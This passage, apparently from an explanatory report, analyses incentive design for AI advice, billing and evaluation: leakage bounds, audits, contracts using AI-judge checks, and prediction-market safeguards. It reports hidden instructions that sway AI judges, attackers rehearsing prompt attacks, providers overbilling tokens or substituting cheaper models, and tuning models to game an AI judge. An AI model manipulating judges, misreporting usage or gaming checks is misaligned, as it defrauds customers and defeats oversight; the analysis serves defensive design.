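The factor of 2 arises because leakage can hurt an honest adviser and help a dishonest one at the same time. Suppose an adviser earns $100 for correctly calling a project a success or a failure, and under the rules, an adviser who sees a 50% chance of success should call failure. If the evaluator records a success 53% of the time whatever the report, an honest adviser earns $47 on average, while one who dishonestly calls success earns $53. The gap is $6, or 2 × $100 × 0.03. If the evaluator leans towards success only when the adviser predicts it, the honest adviser still earns $50 on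 average and the gap is $3.

The condition allows for the larger gap, so ε includes both an evaluator's fixed bias and the report's influence. One of Della Penna's theorems subtracts D from γ in advance, but the condition above counts the two separately.

Suppose L is 100, γ is $12 and D is $5.

| Leakage ε | 2Lε | D + 2Lε | Does honesty surely pay best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | $6 | $11 | Yes |
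| 0.04 | $8 | $13 | Only if payments rise by more than 25% |
| 0.07 | $14 | $19 | No, however large the payments |

Multiplying all payments by c raises γ and L in proportion but leaves D unchanged. The condition becomes

c × (γ − 2Lε) > D

At ε = 0.04, the condition is 4c > 5, so c must be above 1.25. At ε = 0.07, the bracket is negative and no value of c works, because larger payments increase the reward for manipulating the label faster than the reward for honesty. In this example, the guarantee holds at the original payments if leakage is below 0.035, and higher payments can restore it only if leakage is below 0.06.

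An adviser who doesn't meet the condition won't necessarily lie, because the condition is set for the worst case. Raising the stakes also fails if the adviser's outside interest grows with them, as it would for a supplier whose contract is worth more when the client has more to spend.

The experiments on AI judges suggest that leakage of this size is realistic. If simple hidden instructions shift 5% of verdicts in an attacker's favour, ε is at least 0.05, and payments in the example would have to more than double. Attacks as strong as JudgeDeceiver's could raise ε far above the level at which higher payments stop helping.

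Bets can also make D very large. Suppose an adviser to an AI judge holds 50,000 contracts that each pay $1, and a slanted report would raise their chance of winning by 10 percentage points. D is then $5,000. At ε = 0.04, the payments would have to be more than 1,250 times as large, or up to $125,000 for a single report.

### Reducing and limiting leakage

#### Scoring advisers against one another

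A leave-one-out label is based only on the other advisers' reports, so no adviser can determine the label used to score them. Della Penna compares this with paying everyone according to the group's shared decision, using an example in which the decision depends on two yes-or-no facts. Several advisers report on each fact, and the group goes with the majority.

With many advisers, a single report rarely changes the group's decision, so pay based on that decision gives each adviser little reason to be honest. This follows from Della Penna's formulas if each adviser's information is right 70% of the time and pay ranges from $0 to $100:

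| Advisers per fact | Largest possible margin, paid on the group's decision | Margin, paid for matching the other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $26.46 | $22.72 |
| 11 | $10.29 | $32.10 |
| 21 | $3.08 | $37.39 |

With five advisers, it isn't clear which method is better, because the figure for the group's decision is only an upper limit. With 21 advisers, leave-one-out labels give a margin at least 12 times as large as the group's decision does.

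The calculation assumes that advisers make independent mistakes. AI models often make the same mistakes, as Kota's panel of judges showed. A model that corrected a shared mistake could lose money, because its answer would no longer match the others'. Advisers could also agree on an answer in advance and all collect the reward for matching.

#### Random audits

An institution may have a clean but expensive way to judge advice, such as an independent investigation. If it uses that method in a random share a of cases and the ordinary evaluator in the rest, leakage falls to (1 − a)ε. The condition for honesty then holds if

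a > 1 − (γ − D) / (2Lε)

In the worked example, the institution must audit more than 12.5% of cases when ε is 0.04 and more than 50% when ε is 0.07. Audits can therefore restore the guarantee even when no pay increase would.

Audits may be expensive, though. If ordinary evaluation costs $1 and an audit costs $20, auditing half of all cases costs an average of $10.50 per case. Auditing only 40% would lower the average to $8.60, but at ε = 0.07 it would leave leakage at 0.042, which is too high for the guarantee to hold at the original payments. The institution would have to raise the payments to restore the guarantee.

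The audits also have to be unpredictable. If advisers can guess which reports the institution will check, or can write a report that makes a check less likely, they can be dishonest in the reports that are unlikely to be checked.

#### Differential privacy

An institution could test for leakage by holding the decision fixed, replacing one adviser's report with another and seeing whether the label changes. Such tests can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, because no practical number of swaps covers every report an adviser might write. Della Penna proves that a comparison with randomly chosen substitute reports gives a usable benchmark for any payment system, with at most twice the leakage of the best possible benchmark.

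Differential privacy provides an upper limit. It is a mathematical property, originally developed to protect personal data, that restricts how much one person's input can affect a result. An evaluator with privacy level δ can't change the probability of any verdict by more than a factor of e^δ in response to one adviser's report. Leakage is then at most

1 − e^(−δ)

With δ at 0.035, one report can change a verdict's probability by no more than about 3.6%, and leakage is at most 0.0344, just below the worked example's limit of 0.035. If several evaluation steps each have such a bound, their δ values add up, so two steps at 0.02 each give 0.04, which is slightly too high.

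This total is useful because separate checks can miss leakage. Suppose two tests each look like a fair coin flip, but their results match when an adviser is honest and differ when the adviser lies. Neither test shows leakage by itself, but a label based on whether the results match would depend entirely on the report. Applying differential privacy to each step rules this out.

Institutions can achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to the label, but the noise makes the label less informative. If an adviser could completely control a yes-or-no verdict, the evaluator would have to replace about 98% of its verdicts with coin flips to reach δ = 0.035 through noise alone. The label would then contain almost no information about the adviser's work, and γ would nearly vanish. Noise is therefore practical only for limiting a small remaining influence, after the institution has kept most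 of the report away from the evaluator. Della Penna leaves the exact tradeoff between noise and margin to future work.

### What separation leaves unsolved

Leave-one-out labels fail if one person controls several advisers, because an adviser's label may then come from others with the same owner. Advisers who work together repeatedly can also trade favourable evaluations. Each adviser's leakage may be zero because none of them writes their own label, but the group still controls the payments. Della Penna treats collusion and false identities as separate problems that factorization does not solve.

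A label can be wrong or unfair even if no one has manipulated it. If the client's instructions reward speed and ignore safety, the system will pay honest advisers for recommending speed. Two copies of a model share the same biases and may favour text that the model wrote, so giving the evaluator a different prompt doesn't make it independent of an adviser that uses the same model.

The theory shows which report earns the most, but a language model acting as an adviser may not work that out. Della Penna suggests four experiments but reports no results. One would gradually reveal an adviser's report to its evaluator and measure how much the reward for honesty falls. The stronger claim that every robust system of paid advice can take the four-record form remains a conjecture.

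### Billing by the token

AI providers usually charge by the token, and customers see the total but can't easily check it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can inflate the bill without changing the text of the answer. According to the paper's lay summary, the word "Damascus" could be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"), and the customer can't tell which the model produced. Reporting four tokens instead of one quadruples the price of that word.

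If providers must explain how their model generates text, it is hard for them to calculate the most profitable way to overcharge, but the researchers built an algorithm that still overcharged significantly without raising suspicion. They propose charging by the character, since "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it into tokens. This removes the incentive to misreport tokens, but a provider could still earn more by making its answers longer.

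Customers can also pay for work they never see. In a method called self-consistency, a model solves a problem several times and returns its most common answer, and the customer pays for every attempt. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes how a provider could add unnecessary attempts and rearrange them to look natural. Even the best possible statistical audit left room for overcharging when false accusations had to stay below 10%.

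*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested software-only methods for detecting the secret use of a cheaper model and found them unreliable. Tests on the text of answers needed many queries and missed subtle substitutions, and methods based on the model's word probabilities also failed. The customer can rely on special hardware instead only if the provider cooperates.

### Settling for second-best service

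*Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on competition between providers instead of detecting every substitution. A customer with many queries announces the rules in advance, and each provider decides how good a model to run and how many tokens to report. In the paper's setup, an honest provider's charges only cover the cost of running its model, so a provider can profit only by cutting quality or overreporting tokens.

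The customer divides the queries into four stages:

1. Each provider answers a batch of test queries. The customer works out the average value of each provider's answers after subtracting the price.
2. The best provider receives most of the remaining queries. The customer tells it how much value the second-best provider delivered and drops it if its average falls too far below that level.
3. If the best provider has met the target, it receives a batch of queries that nobody checks. The other providers also receive unchecked batches.
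4. Providers can receive more unchecked queries, and those whose test answers were better and shorter get more of them.

Suppose the best provider's honest service is worth 80 cents per query to the customer, net of the price, and the second-best provider's is worth 60 cents. In the main stage, the customer gets about 60 cents per query, and the best provider can save money as long as it delivers that much. The unchecked queries are in effect a bonus, because providers can use the cheapest model and charge for the longest possible answer. This bonus gives providers a reason to be honest during the test stage.

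Cao and colleagues prove that each provider does nearly as well as it can by following this plan, whatever the others do. The customer's average value per query approaches the second-best level as the number of queries grows. They also prove that no approximately incentive-compatible system can guarantee the customer any fixed share of the gap between the second-best and best levels.

The guarantee is weak for moderate numbers of queries. With a million queries and the simulation's settings, the main error term in the guarantee is about 219,000 before any constant multiplier, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1. The simulated results were better than this suggests, and the customer's total stayed close to the second-best level when every provider followed the plan. Averaged over many combinations of rival strategies, the best provider gave the customer a total value of about 611,000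 by following the plan, roughly three-quarters of the total of about 808,000 it gave by being completely honest.

Collusion could lower that share. The best provider could pay its closest rival to do badly in the test stage, which would lower the target for the main stage. Cao and colleagues assume that providers don't collude, that better models always cost more to run, that providers know how good their own models are, and that the customer follows the announced rules.

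*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes an auction that uses a similar principle. Providers that meet a quality threshold bid their cost of answering a query, and the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. If the two lowest costs are $1.00 and $1.40, the winner receives $1.40 and keeps 40 cents. As in an ordinary second-price auction, bidders gain nothing by misstating their cost. In tests, the winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality threshold. The method saves customers the most when several providers have similar costs.

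### Paying for measured quality

A customer can instead pay according to how good the answer is. But checking quality costs money, and cheap checks are sometimes wrong. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a cheap check and paying for a detailed one only when the first result makes it worthwhile.

Suppose a good model costs the provider $1 per task and a poor model costs almost nothing. The good model's work passes a cheap automatic check 90% of the time, and the poor model's work passes 60% of the time. A detailed check costs the customer 50 cents, and the good model's work passes it 95% of the time, compared with 20% for the poor model's. The two checks make independent errors. The customer has to offer a bonus large enough that using the good model raises the provider's expected pay by $1.

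| When the provider receives the bonus | Bonus | Customer's average cost, including checks |
|---|---|---|
| It passes the cheap check, with no detailed check | $3.33 | $3.00 |
| It passes a detailed check on every task | $1.33 | $1.77 |
| It passes the cheap check and then the detailed one | $1.36 | $1.61 |

The combined contract costs the least because the customer avoids paying for a detailed check on work that has already failed. Saig and colleagues prove that when the checks are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model, the best contract never needs to reward more than one combination of results. They also give efficient ways to find the best contract when there are only a few possible models or check results, but in general, finding even an approximately optimal contract is computationally intractable. In their experiments on answering questions and writing code,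 adaptive contracts did better for customers than non-adaptive ones.

Sometimes checking costs as much as the customer would gain from the better model. In one example, good work is worth $2 to the customer and costs the provider $1, but the customer can identify it only with a $1 check. After paying the provider's cost and for the check, the customer gains nothing.

The customer could reduce the cost further by checking less often. In the combined contract, it could carry out the detailed check on a random 1% of the work that passes the cheap check and offer a bonus of about $136 instead of $1.36. The provider's expected pay would stay the same, and the average cost of detailed checks would fall from 45 cents to less than half a cent. In theory, the customer could keep lowering the share of work it checks in detail and raising the bonus until the detailed checks cost almost nothing.

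Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and study two restrictions. In one, the customer can't commit to a fixed chance of checking. In the other, a detailed check can reduce the provider's payment but can't increase it. Random checks can still help under either restriction, but they are no longer almost free.

These contracts assume that better models are more likely to do better on each check. A provider can break that assumption by tuning a poor model to the check. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. If the cheap check rewards long answers or certain keywords, a poor model can easily provide them. If the detailed check uses an AI judge, the provider can train its model to write what that judge rates highly.

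Suppose the provider in the combined contract tunes its poor model to pass the detailed check 85% of the time instead of 20%, without making its work more useful. The poor model would then earn the provider an average of 69 cents per task, while the good model would earn 16 cents after its $1 cost. The customer would pay less than before and get poor work that usually passed both checks. Secret or changing questions would make such tuning harder, as they would for leaderboards that use fixed tests.

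## What stronger safeguards cost in user trust

The audits, thresholds and identity checks that make manipulation harder also affect honest users. Winners may wait longer to be paid, and voters may have to show identification. If enough of them leave, rankings become easier to manipulate, because it takes fewer fake votes to outweigh the remaining honest ones.

### Felt and earned trust

An output deserves users' trust when the money that depends on it has not affected it, but users can misjudge which outputs deserve it. In an experiment called Project Deal, AI models traded goods on people's behalf. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same bike sold for $38 when a weaker Claude model sold it and for $65 when a stronger one did. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

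Some people may have minded the price even though the ratings were equal. A high price pleases the seller and annoys the buyer, so if the ratings combined both sides, the two reactions may have cancelled out. Either way, a platform that looked only at average ratings would have missed the difference between the models.

Project Deal compared two AI models, so it can't show whether people would have found a human fairer. To test this for settlement, researchers could show people the same contract ruling and tell some that a person made it and others that an AI model did. They would need to analyse winners and losers separately, because losers have a reason to call any ruling unfair. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 400 people in each group.

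The same design could test an explanation, a hearing or an appeal, as long as some of the rulings were wrong. A useful explanation would make people more willing to accept right rulings and quicker to spot wrong ones. If it increased acceptance of right and wrong rulings equally, it would only increase the trust people feel. An AI judge's own explanation may not help people spot wrong rulings, since the models Wanjura and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the hidden instructions in the work they graded.

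The evidence from traders is mostly anecdotal. Andrew Hall writes in his essay for a16z crypto that he has watched people abandon prediction markets they used to love after a ruling seemed to contradict the spirit of their bet. He gives no figures for how many left or came back. Suspicion can also spread without any manipulation. After the invented election polls of August 2026, a Democratic strategist told NPR, the US public radio network, that everyone had first suspected a scheme to profit from bets, and that this showed how vulnerable the markets were.

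### Publishing and freezing the judge

Hall wants traders to be able to inspect an AI judge's model, prompt and sources through a simple interface, not in the fine print. That would also let attackers test their attacks in private. If each new wording of an attack has an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge, an attacker who tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works. These tests are less reliable when the judge will also read news that hasn't been written yet.

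A platform could instead keep the prompt secret and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the prompt. After the ruling, the platform would reveal the prompt so that anyone could check it against the fingerprint. Attackers couldn't rehearse with the exact prompt, and the platform couldn't secretly replace it. However, traders would bet without knowing how the judge treats borderline cases, and an employee who had seen the prompt would have an advantage over them.

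Another option is to publish five prompts and draw one at random after trading closes. An attack that fools the judge under only one prompt would then work 20% of the time. But two identical contracts could receive different rulings because of the draw, which would be hard to justify to the trader who lost.

Freezing the model prevents tampering but also preserves its mistakes. Suppose someone discovers in March that the model judging a December contract misreads one kind of official notice. Traders who know about the flaw can profit from those who don't, and the platform can't fix it without breaking its promise not to change the model. Hall replies that it is more important for a judge to be predictable than perfect. That is reasonable for professionals who study the model, but less so for someone who bets once a year.

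*The Market Is the Reward* recommends changing market rules only between contracts, on a public schedule. This would work well for five-minute contracts, but a year-long contract could keep a known flaw for most of its term. The paper also considers the objection that fixed rules are easier to understand and audit than rules adjusted by a learning system. It recommends keeping the fixed rule wherever giving the learning system firm limits and a human dispute procedure would remove the benefits of learning.

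The developer may also withdraw a frozen model before the contract settles. A downloadable model avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but it also lets attackers test their methods as often as they like without the developer seeing them. If the contract names a replacement model instead, traders have two models to study. Someone who knows that the replacement would produce a different outcome could also profit from early news of the withdrawal.

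### Delays and settlement windows

Delaying payment gives a settlement source time to find fraud. Spotify found fraud on its chart too late for the market that depended on it. A delay costs little on a single bet. At 4% annual interest, waiting a week for $100 costs the winner about 8 cents. But a trader who reuses the same $100 in every five-minute Bitcoin round can bet 288 times a day, and a one-day hold would reduce that to once a day.

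An exchange could pay small winners immediately and hold only the largest payouts. Suppose it pays $30,000 to small winners, holds $70,000, and then finds that the result was fraudulent. It now owes $100,000 to the people who bet the other way, so it has to either recover $30,000 from small winners who did nothing wrong or cover that amount itself.

Some investors have accepted slower trading. *The Market Is the Reward* cites figures from Euronext Amsterdam, a stock exchange where large-company shares trade continuously during the day and in an auction at the close. Excluding firms that trade for themselves, the continuous market's portion of trading fell from 65% in 2020 to under 45% in 2025 as orders moved to the closing auction. However, these investors were waiting to trade rather than to be paid, and they may have wanted the closing price for other reasons.

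#### The Bitcoin study's remedies

In a June 2026 study of five-minute Bitcoin contracts, Dai and colleagues propose two remedies that don't hold back payouts. One is a longer contract, which gives ordinary trading more time to move the price, so a last-moment push is less likely to decide the result. Net orders on Binance rose by about 7% in the last ten seconds of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. The researchers also found no sign that the price jumped and then fell back, as it tends to do after a push not driven by news.

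The other remedy is to settle on an average price. Polymarket announced this change on July 30 and extended the average to 60 seconds on August 14. Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in suspicious rounds during the 79 days before the change. Over an equal period afterwards, the same wallets made $8,000.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because wallets chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse later anyway. The trading data are better evidence, since they don't depend on who made money. After the change, upsets were no more likely following late orders against the favourite than in normal rounds.

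Averaging has a drawback for users, because the result may no longer match the price they see at the close. Suppose Bitcoin is $10 below its starting price for 50 seconds of the last minute and $30 above it for the final ten. The average is about $3 below the starting price, so the "up" contract loses even though Bitcoin finished higher. A newcomer could feel cheated, even though this kind of settlement is harder to manipulate. Dai and colleagues measured orders and profits, so their results can't show how traders felt about the new rule.

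Averaging would help a leaderboard market by limiting the effect of fake votes that are later removed. Unlike a late Bitcoin order, whose effect partly fades within seconds, a fake vote counts until the site removes it. If a market used a model's average rating over a week, and Arena deleted fake votes after two days, the votes would affect only two of the seven days in the average. Undetected fake votes would still have their full effect. The contract would also need a rule for a strong model released partway through the week, and traders who had bet on it might object to counting the days before its release.

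### Final rulings, hearings and appeals

An appeal can correct obvious mistakes, but it also gives traders someone to influence. Whether it reduces errors depends on how often it overturns correct rulings. Suppose an AI judge settles 1,000 contracts, gets 100 wrong, and the losing side always appeals. If a human panel corrects 80% of the wrong rulings and overturns 5% of the correct ones, the final count is 65 errors. If interested parties can get the panel to overturn 12% of the correct rulings, the count rises to 128, more than with no appeal. In this example, the panel increases errors once it overturns more than about 9% of correct rulings.

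Involving people does not guarantee better decisions. *The Market Is the Reward* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A human panel could still improve on an AI judge if people are better at the disputed cases. A platform therefore has to measure both whether its panel makes rulings more accurate and whether users like having one.

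Requiring a bond that the appellant loses if the appeal fails would discourage weak appeals, but it would burden small traders more than large ones. A $500 bond is 1% of a $50,000 position but ten times a $50 bet. Letting small traders appeal for free would be fairer, but a large trader could qualify by splitting a position among many accounts.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. A platform could choose panel members at random from people with no position in the contract, but it would need to know who owns each account. *The Market Is the Reward* similarly recommends keeping trading separate from adjudication, even when a single AI system could do both more cheaply.

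#### Letting people give evidence

A hearing lets traders present their case before the ruling, which may correct mistakes as well as make people feel heard. In another experiment, Project Swap, AI agents traded books for 201 people. Measured by participants' own rankings of the books, the result scored 0.55 out of a possible 0.89, and 85% of the shortfall arose because the agents knew people's preferences only imprecisely. This supports hearings only partly, because people know which books they would like, but a trader may know no more than the judge about what happened.

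Hearings also give interested parties a direct way to put misleading text in front of an AI judge. Paying for evidence can make this worse. *The Market Is the Reward* simulated a monitor that supplied reports on up to 60 contracts. When the monitor earned a payment for each report, it repeated old ones, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts per run rose from 0.80 to 2.22. Paying only for new evidence would reduce the incentive to repeat reports, but someone would have to decide what counts as new. The traders and monitor were simulated, so the result can't show whether people would find such a hearing fair.

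### Random audits and equal pay

Random audits save money by checking only some of the work, but two people who do equally good work can receive very different pay. In an extreme case, a contract that Saig and colleagues considered unrealistic, the customer runs a cheap first check, examines 1% of the remaining work in detail, and pays about $136 for each task that passes. A provider who uses the good model earns an average of $1.16 per task, enough to cover its $1 cost.

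On any single task, however, the provider has less than a 1% chance of being paid. After 100 good tasks, the provider has a 42% chance of having earned nothing and lost $100. The average is the same for everyone, but the risk matters much more to a freelancer than to a large company, whose income over 10,000 tasks would typically differ from the expected amount by only about 11%.

Paying advisers based on random audits of some reports and ordinary evaluations of the rest has a milder version of this problem. Suppose an ordinary evaluator wrongly marks down one good report in ten and an audit never does. If a good mark is worth $100 and a bad one nothing, an adviser whose good report is audited receives $100, while an adviser whose equally good report isn't audited receives $90 on average. The institution can reduce the gap by improving the ordinary evaluation or by letting advisers request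 an audit after a bad mark. Random audits would still be needed, because an adviser who had fooled the evaluator wouldn't request one.

### Identity checks and limits on traders

An identity check for Arena voters would make fake accounts more expensive. It would also drive away some honest voters, who would lose their say in the ranking. With fewer honest votes, an attacker would need proportionally fewer fake ones to move a model up or down. Suppose an attacker needs 300 accounts at $1 each. If a check raises the price to $10 but drives away half the honest voters, the attacker needs 150 accounts and pays $1,500 instead of $300.

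The voters who leave may also have different preferences from those who stay. Suppose 70% of voters are willing to show identification and choose model A over model B 52% of the time, while the others choose A only 40% of the time. Model B leads among all voters with 51.6%, but if an identity check drives away the second group, A leads with 52% even though nobody cheated. The vote-rigging studies simulated attackers, so they can't show how many honest voters would refuse such a check.

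Traders on US exchanges will soon have less anonymity. In November 2026 the CFTC issued a rule that moves event contracts to the reporting system for futures from January 29, 2027, and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The rule covers certain contracts for which traders put up the full possible loss in advance. Its requirements take effect in stages, the last a year after publication (Foley & Lardner, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

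Giving traders' names to a regulator in private should help investigators link trades to people, and it can expose cheats whom academics would miss. But it does not let outsiders check the market themselves, so the public has to trust that the regulator is looking. On Polymarket's overseas platform, anyone can see every trade but not the trader's name. Dai and colleagues could follow the profits of about 243,000 wallets only because those trades are on a public blockchain.

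Users can also avoid identity checks by trading elsewhere, such as on Polymarket's overseas platform, which NPR describes as more popular than its US app. That platform's popularity is weak evidence that traders value privacy, because the two platforms also differ in other ways, including who can use them. The CFTC warns that banning contracts may similarly push trading to foreign platforms with less supervision.

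#### Insiders

Exchanges have added their own restrictions on insiders. Kalshi forbids political staff to bet on their own races and claims to have blocked dozens of people who tried to trade on inside information. In June 2026 it introduced mandatory employment verification in sensitive markets, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. A similar check in markets on AI models could stop an AI company's employee from betting on a release date they knew, but it wouldn't stop a friend with the same information. Every trader in those markets would have to reveal where they work, including the large majority who have no inside information.

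Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, objects that platforms catch manipulators only after they have acted. Kalshi's advance checks partly address that complaint, but the number of people it has blocked doesn't measure how many got through.

#### Position limits

A position limit reduces the reward for manipulation without requiring anyone to detect it. Its effect depends on whether it applies to the possible payout or to the money spent. In the earlier example of a trader whose purchases pushed the price up from 20 cents, the largest possible gain was $31,250 before the cost of the attack. A $25,000 limit on the possible payout would let the trader hold 25,000 contracts and gain $11,250. The same limit on money spent would let the trader buy about 72,500 contracts and gain about $25,700. Kalshi's $25,000 accountability level for its LiveBench market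 is looser than either of these limits.

Limits also depend on identity checks, because one person with three anonymous accounts could hold 25,000 contracts in each and gain $26,250 from the same attack. Three people acting together could do the same. Most ordinary traders would never notice a $25,000 limit, which mainly restricts large traders, including honest ones who would correct a false price.

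Such corrections can be fast. Kalshi says a trader who tried to move the odds in the Los Angeles mayoral primary by putting more than $1 million on a candidate shifted them for only nine seconds. A position limit helps more against a trader who can change the result, because no such correction follows.

### US rules

Exchanges that register with the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". CFTC staff repeated this requirement and the duty to monitor trading in real time in an advisory on March 12, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?*. Exchanges self-certify that their contracts comply, and the standard doesn't specify how cheap or profitable an attack would have to be for a contract to fail. An exchange could make the standard more concrete by comparing the largest possible gain from a contract with the cost of the cheapest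 known way to manipulate its settlement source.

Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise the concern behind this requirement. Their evidence is strongest for the five-minute contract on Polymarket's blockchain platform before it began settling on an average price. The fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule but showed little sign of manipulation, so an exchange would have to assess each contract's length and settlement method as well as its subject.

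The CFTC's public interest rule adds a separate review for contracts that involve illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The agency proposed the rule in June and approved it on December 4, to take effect 60 days later, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). Under the proposal, the CFTC would consider whether such a contract had a particular risk of manipulation, weaknesses in its settlement or a risk of insider trading. No single factor would be decisive, and the review could take 90 days.

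Bets on AI leaderboards would probably fall outside this review. The proposal defined gaming as an activity people usually do for recreation or to entertain others, with results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. It excluded elections and prizes such as the Academy Awards, which depend on voters' judgment. A ranking by users' votes looks more like those than like a football match. Replacing human judges with an algorithm would not by itself change how the CFTC classified a competition. Even if leaderboard bets fall outside the review, the general requirement on manipulation still applies to them.

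*Trump administration proposes new rules on prediction markets* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the sports contracts singled out in the June proposal included bets on injuries, referees' decisions and the type of pitch that opens a baseball game. Such bets worry the regulator because one person can control the result, just as a developer could control how its own model answers a particular question. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the proposal "too slow, too meager & too dangerous". Critics wanted the CFTC to go further, for example by banning all bets on individual athletes or raising the minimum age from 18 to 21.

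A second proposal, which the CFTC published on December 3, would prohibit deceptive marketing, according to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026). The ban would cover testimonials that leave out the risk of loss and promotions by people who hide their ties to a platform. Such advertising can make people trust a market without making its settlements more reliable.

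The same proposal would require clearinghouses, which hold traders' money and make the payouts, to keep customers' funds separate from their own. The CFTC gives the example of LedgerX, a registered company that belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Because LedgerX had held its customers' money separately, they kept it when FTX collapsed, whether or not they knew about the protection.
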